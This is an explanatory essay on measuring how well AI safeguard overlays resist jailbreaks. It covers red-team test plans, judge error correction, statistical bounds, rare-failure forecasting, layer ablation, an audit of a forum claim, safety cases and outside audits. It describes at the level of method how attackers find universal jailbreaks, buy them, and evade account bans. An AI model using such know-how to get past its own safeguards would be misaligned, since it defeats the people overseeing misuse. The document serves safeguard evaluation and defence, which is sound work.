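| Objection | In the overlay's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past it | Skilled outsiders who know the design spend more effort than the expected attacker would, and find no universal jailbreak | They find one with less effort, or one becomes public and the developer can't fix it in time |
| Results don't carry over | On new data sources, languages and tasks, detection and false alarms stay within a margin that the developer set in advance | Either gets worse by more than the margin |
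| The underlying model stays dangerous | The model does little harm with the overlay off, or only a small, monitored group can run it that way | The model is far more dangerous with the overlay off, and outsiders have a realistic way to get it |

A single universal jailbreak proves that people can break the overlay. However many attacks fail, a developer can show only how much effort wasn't enough to break it, not that it can't be broken.

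Whether results carry over to a new situation is easier to settle, as long as someone specifies the situation. For example, a few thousand test requests in Hindi will usually show whether a classifier works in that language. For situations that nobody has thought of, testing offers only indirect evidence, such as how well the classifier performed in earlier situations that nobody had expected.

The last objection is true of every overlay by definition, so the useful question is how much it matters. Testers can measure the safety gap by running the same tasks with the overlay on and off, although they may underestimate it if they don't get the model to perform at its best. The likelihood that someone steals the weights depends on the company's computer security, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

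The same table works for parametric controls, but testers also need to check individual inputs and unrelated behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that some steering vectors worked reasonably well on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

### A test plan

A company testing whether a classifier stops its chatbot from helping people make chemical weapons should first write down whom it wants to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts anything over two weeks of work as a serious attempt. A classifier that is good enough against this person could be useless against a government laboratory, so a result is hard to interpret without a stated attacker.

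The company also needs a list of harmful requests that experts agree on. Timm and colleagues had two outside specialists rate each of their 180 most technical requests. The specialists checked that each request made scientific sense, went beyond ordinary dual-use questions, and couldn't be made to look innocent just by rewording it. They still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

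Next, the company runs these requests with the classifier on and off to separate the classifier's effect from the model's own refusals and knowledge gaps.

The company should then choose the highest false-positive rate it will accept, set the threshold to match, and keep that threshold for every later test. Otherwise it can report excellent detection at a strict threshold and few false alarms at a loose one, even though no single threshold achieves both. Checking a low rate requires many harmless requests. Ten false alarms in 10,000 requests give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The harmless set should include many questions from chemistry students and pharmacists, whom the classifier affects most.

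To test whether the results generalize, the company excludes entire attack families and data sources from training, as Fomin and Kanwat did. It also states beforehand how large a drop in performance it will tolerate. The old and new test sets should contain the same share of harmless requests, because a difference in that share accounted for part of the benchmark gap that Young reported.

Adaptive attackers should then test the system. Static tests can't replace them, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke defences that had looked almost perfect. The company should publish the attackers' budget in hours, queries and money, and say what they knew about the design. Clymer and colleagues would pay attackers large sums for success and ensure they own no shares in the company. They would also let attackers look for jailbreaks online or buy them, since a criminal could do the same. Apart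 from the routine patching that real attackers would also face, the company shouldn't train the classifier on the testers' attacks, because it would learn to stop those particular testers.

Clymer and colleagues recommend reporting a curve for each tester that shows how many harmful requests the tester has fulfilled after a given number of hours. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The curve also shows what happens after the first success. Two systems might both produce no harmful answers for 40 hours, after which one produces a single harmful answer and the other answers every request.

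Account bans complicate such tests because testers who are repeatedly banned spend their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three hours and a tester triggers 20 bans, the developer adds 60 hours to that tester's total.

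### Checking the judge

Automated attacks produce too many answers for people to read, so evaluators usually use a language model to identify which ones succeeded. FAR.AI's tests used three automated judges. One scored how fully the answer complied, another checked whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and the third scored how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

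To check these judges, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and disagreed with the judges on 84. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict and reversed the original human label in 18. More than a fifth of the judges' apparent errors were therefore human errors, which is a good reason to have people label difficult cases twice.

The corrected labels are the basis for the error rates mentioned earlier: the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If t is the true success rate, we would expect the judges to report:

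reported rate = 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

A reported rate of 50% would therefore mean a true rate of about 64%. For a strong overlay, false successes are the bigger problem, because a reported rate of 2% could consist entirely of judging errors. Someone should therefore read every reported success and a random sample of the failures. However, FAR.AI's labellers could tell whether an answer was specific, but not whether the instructions would work, because they weren't specialists in chemistry or biology.

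### What a clean result can show

If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of 300 straight failures is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). FAR.AI's minimum cost rests on the same reasoning. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no successful attack, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

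This bound applies only to attacks chosen at random in the same way as the tested ones, and real attackers don't choose at random. Imagine 1,000 possible techniques, two of which always work. A random sample of 300 would miss both about half the time, and the tester would correctly report a success rate below 1%, since the average over all the techniques is 0.2%. But an attacker who finds one of the two will keep using it and always succeed.

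Counting attempts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 12 experts each spend 40 hours on a system and send 50,000 queries between them without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.006% on the success rate per query. But each expert's queries build on the previous ones, so it is safer to count experts. The 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would succeed in 40 hours is then about 22%, which is too high to reassure a company whose system attracts hundreds of equally skilled attackers.

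Testers also need enough trials to confirm that a jailbreak works. Timm and colleagues count a technique as a universal jailbreak if it works at least 75% of the time. They calculate that reliably distinguishing a 75% success rate from an 85% one would take 103 requests. Their final round had only 72 per domain. A technique that worked on 54 of those would just qualify, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 64% to 84%.

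### Forecasting rare failures

A company might test a language model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. The method uses the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that doesn't cause a failure on one try may still have a small chance of causing one, which the paper calls the request's elicitation probability.

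The forecast depends on the requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, the highest values tend towards one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line for the highest scores:

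log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to larger n. In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of requests (n) | −log p | Probability for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
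| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Sending each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably have produced no failures. But among a million requests, we should expect one that causes a failure about one time in 18.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72%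 for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would work more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is:

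1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of requests are below the limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it is about 63%. The paper used 30% of 7,725 requests to estimate this chance for the other 70%, and the estimates were reliable at several values of τ.

Both methods assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. This is reasonable for ordinary use, at least until people find new uses for the model, and for attackers who try jailbreaks from a known source without adjusting them. Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt, so a developer should expect the worst real attack to be more effective than forecast. If testers measure the probabilities for the whole system and not just for the model, the forecasts can still show when an overlay's test found no failures only because it was too small.

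### What flags can show after release

Once the product is in use, the developer can count how often the classifier raises a flag, but most flags will be wrong if real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Ten million requests would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
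| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 5,000 |

The classifier is very good by ordinary standards, but only 99 of its roughly 5,100 flags, or 2%, are correct. The rest fall on people who have done nothing wrong. This may be acceptable if a flag means that a weaker model answers one question, but it would be a terrible basis for banning accounts or calling the police.

A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 94 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so 65% of the remaining flags are correct.

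Finding what the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, one harmful request is among almost ten million that raised no flag. If staff read 10,000 of these at random, they would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A low count of known misuse is therefore weak evidence of how much the classifier misses. The developer could learn more by regularly sending known attacks through the live system, paying outsiders to report new jailbreaks, and searching old conversations again with better tools. By having Claude assess past conversations, Anthropic found large-scale misuse of its models that its other methods had missed.

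### Which layer does the work?

To find out which safeguards are useful, testers have to switch each one on and off separately, because comparing a system with all of them on and all of them off shows only their combined effect. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks succeed with no safeguards, 20 with refusal training alone and 10 with the classifier alone. Refusal training then lets through a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks, and the classifier an eighth. If they fail independently, about 80 × ¼ × ⅛ = 2.5 attacks should get past both. If the classifier misses only attacks that refusal training also misses, all 10 will get through. Counting how many do so with both switched on would directly test OpenAI's hope that its refusals and classifiers don't make the same mistakes.

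The number of combinations doubles with every layer, so ten layers have 1,024. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, propose a cheaper method for guardrails that consist of instructions in the prompt. They give each guardrail a probability θ of being switched on, starting with a guess centred on 0.5, then look for values that bring the model's outputs closer to the answers experts expect. A guardrail is worth keeping if its θ ends up well above 0.5 and should be removed if it ends up well below. To save money, they can train a small network to imitate the language model instead of querying the language model for every combination.

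The tests covered judging résumés and predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and included some useless guardrails that the method was supposed to reject. The guardrails the method selected matched expert expectations better than the model alone did.

Their work doesn't cover jailbreaks, and the method would need to change before anyone used it for them. It compares the overall distribution of outputs with the experts' distribution, not individual answers. If 10 of 100 requests were harmful, a filter that blocked 10 harmless requests and allowed all 10 harmful ones would match the expected distribution perfectly. For safety, a count of the attacks each combination stops is easier to interpret.

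Small developers can do this too. In a forum post, Satcha describes removing parts of a three-layer wrapper. In 73 tests, no two layers were enough, and removing each layer led to a different kind of failure. But the post gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell how much each layer contributed.

### An audit of one claim

The same questions apply to the promising results that often come from people without a laboratory. jfdom (2025) reports in *1.75% ASR On HarmBench achievable with a zeroshot context injection* that a system prompt cut Mistral 7B's attack success rate from 54% to 1.75%. The prompt, SEED 4.1, is 9,917 characters long and follows the structure of the Lord's Prayer. It instructs the model to put truth before its goals.

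The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post because a detector flagged it as probably written by a language model. The rejection doesn't affect whether the numbers are right. jfdom published the prompt, the test requests and the code, while some companies publish less.

The test used 400 HarmBench requests, so 1.75% is seven failures:

| Type of request | Requests | Harmful answers without SEED | With SEED | 95% interval with SEED |
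|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 110 | 0 | 0–1.9% |
| With background text | 100 | 85 | 7 | 3.4–13.7% |
| Copyright | 100 | 21 | 0 | 0–3.7% |
| All | 400 | 216 | 7 | 0.9–3.6% |

A fall from 216 to seven is too large to be due to chance. If the data are accurate, the prompt made this model much less likely to give answers that the classifier labels harmful, at least for these requests. jfdom also made the right comparison by running the same requests with and without the prompt.

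A second breakdown in the post, by subject, gives a rate of 0% for all seven of the benchmark's subjects. This is inconsistent with the seven failures if those subjects cover all 400 requests.

A bigger problem is that the test seems to have involved no attacks. davfd's setup guide for the project, *Foundation Alignment SEED 4.1*, describes loading the requests, generating answers with and without the prompt, and classifying them, but doesn't mention any jailbreak technique. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods, according to *HarmBench*, Stanford AIMS Lab's page about the benchmark. The 1.75% is therefore the rate at which the model complied with openly harmful requests. It isn't comparable with the 9.8% that Zou and colleagues reported for circuit breakers on a Mistral model, because that figure averages over nine kinds of attack as well as plain requests. The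 post gives no source for its claim that earlier methods typically reduce harm by 60–70%.

The post also doesn't report any test on harmless requests. A prompt that made the model refuse everything would score 0%, which is better than SEED. jfdom says that the prompt's effect on other abilities still needs testing, as do attacks designed against the prompt, other languages, and long conversations. These untested areas include most of what a developer would need to know before using the prompt.

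The post also credits the prompt's philosophical foundation for the result. To test that, jfdom would have to compare SEED with an equally long prompt of ordinary safety instructions. If both gave about the same result, the philosophy probably wouldn't be the cause.

Finally, nobody reports checking the classifier's verdicts by hand. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers, as FAR.AI's did, would produce about nine false failures in 400 answers, so all seven failures could be mistakes. The classifier could also have missed some real failures. Neither the post nor the guide says whether jfdom revised earlier versions of SEED using the same 400 requests, which would make the result look better than it would on new requests.

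Filling most of these gaps would take little computing time. jfdom estimates that the full test takes six to eight hours on one graphics card. A few more runs could cover harmless requests, an ordinary safety prompt and several known jailbreaks. Until then, the post provides good evidence that a prompt can make a small model refuse plain harmful requests, but almost no evidence about resistance to attack.

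### Turning evidence into a decision

A company can't decide whether to release a model from test results alone, even excellent ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, describes the safeguards, and collects evidence that they work. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or review some of the evidence. It also asks developers to include the measures that keep safeguards effective over time, which a test on release day can't assess.

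The last of these steps is the hardest, because someone has to decide how many hours of jailbreaking are enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a problem of setting thresholds and recommends the approach of Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute. They propose a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example covers novices who use an AI assistant through a company's service.

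The central calculation estimates the yearly harm from misuse:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards make each attempt take longer:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Someone who needs r answers and gets Q per day from an unguarded model would finish in r/Q days. E(r), taken from the red team's curves, is the extra time needed to get those answers past the safeguards.

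Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon, and each needs 300 answers from the assistant at ten a day. Without safeguards this takes 30 days. If half of them persist that long and 10% of those succeed, there are 0.5 successes a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days and only one person in ten would persist for 90, the same 10% success rate gives 0.1 successes a year. If 0.04 successes a year would have happened without any AI, the assistant adds 0.46 a year without safeguards and 0.06 with them. The company then multiplies the added successes by D and compares the result with the limit it set beforehand.

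If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops to almost nothing and the added risk climbs back towards 0.46. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need weeks to use the answers. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, it took three months to cross the limit, so the developer in their example promises to fix problems within a month, by restricting access to the model if necessary. The developer also keeps its red team working after release. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, so a real company would have to calculate its own deadline.

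A safety case is useful partly because it makes weak points easy to find. Clymer and colleagues break their main claim into smaller ones and list the evidence for each, much of which is expert judgment. Their claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the company's own commitments and on their judgment, given in one sentence, that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That judgment needs much more support for a model whose weights are worth billions of dollars, and no other part of the case covers whether an outsider could remove the safeguards.

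Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions are false, but they think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that a newly published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. It probably would, since a working method might attract people who otherwise wouldn't bother. The approach is also hard to apply when someone can do great harm with a few requests or within a few days, because the developer would have no time to respond. It therefore suits biological and chemical weapons better than some cyberattacks. And if a company picks a very cautious value for every input, the model may trigger so many alarms that people start to ignore them.

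FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a much simpler test. Version 1.0 requires that none of its known jailbreak techniques, or combinations that an attacker could easily find, reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure. Failing, however, means that the developer hasn't used defences that its competitors have already deployed and publicly described. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July 2026, which is enough to conclude, without an elaborate risk model, that their safeguards should improve.

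FAR.AI's test requests are all harmful, so a model that refused every question would meet the standard. GovAI's recommendation would fix this by having companies report false-positive rates on harmless prompts as well as results on harmful ones. GovAI also recommends a separate assessment for each way of offering a model. That would have made a difference for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but very different safeguards. It also wants companies to say in advance how much stronger the safeguards must become as a model gets better at biology. Otherwise, a company could keep passing the same test with increasingly dangerous models.

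### What outside assessors need to see

Companies run or pay for most of the tests described so far, and they choose what to publish. An outside assessor can correct for this only with enough access. In early 2026, the non-profit METR piloted broader access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also said that, except where noted, the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions.

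In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions depended on such material, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust. By comparison, Anthropic's summary of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 gave no figures and didn't describe the tests.

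METR studied what AI agents might do on their own inside the companies, not whether outsiders could get past a classifier. Assessing an overlay would require different material, including the classifier's scores and thresholds, a history of known jailbreaks and how long each took to fix, and a sample of flagged conversations. The conversations are the most sensitive of these because they belong to users, but an assessor wouldn't need many. If specialists read 1,000 random flags and found 20 harmful requests, they would know that between 1.3% and 3.1% of all flags were correct. For Fable 5, this would replace an upper bound on false alarms with an estimate.
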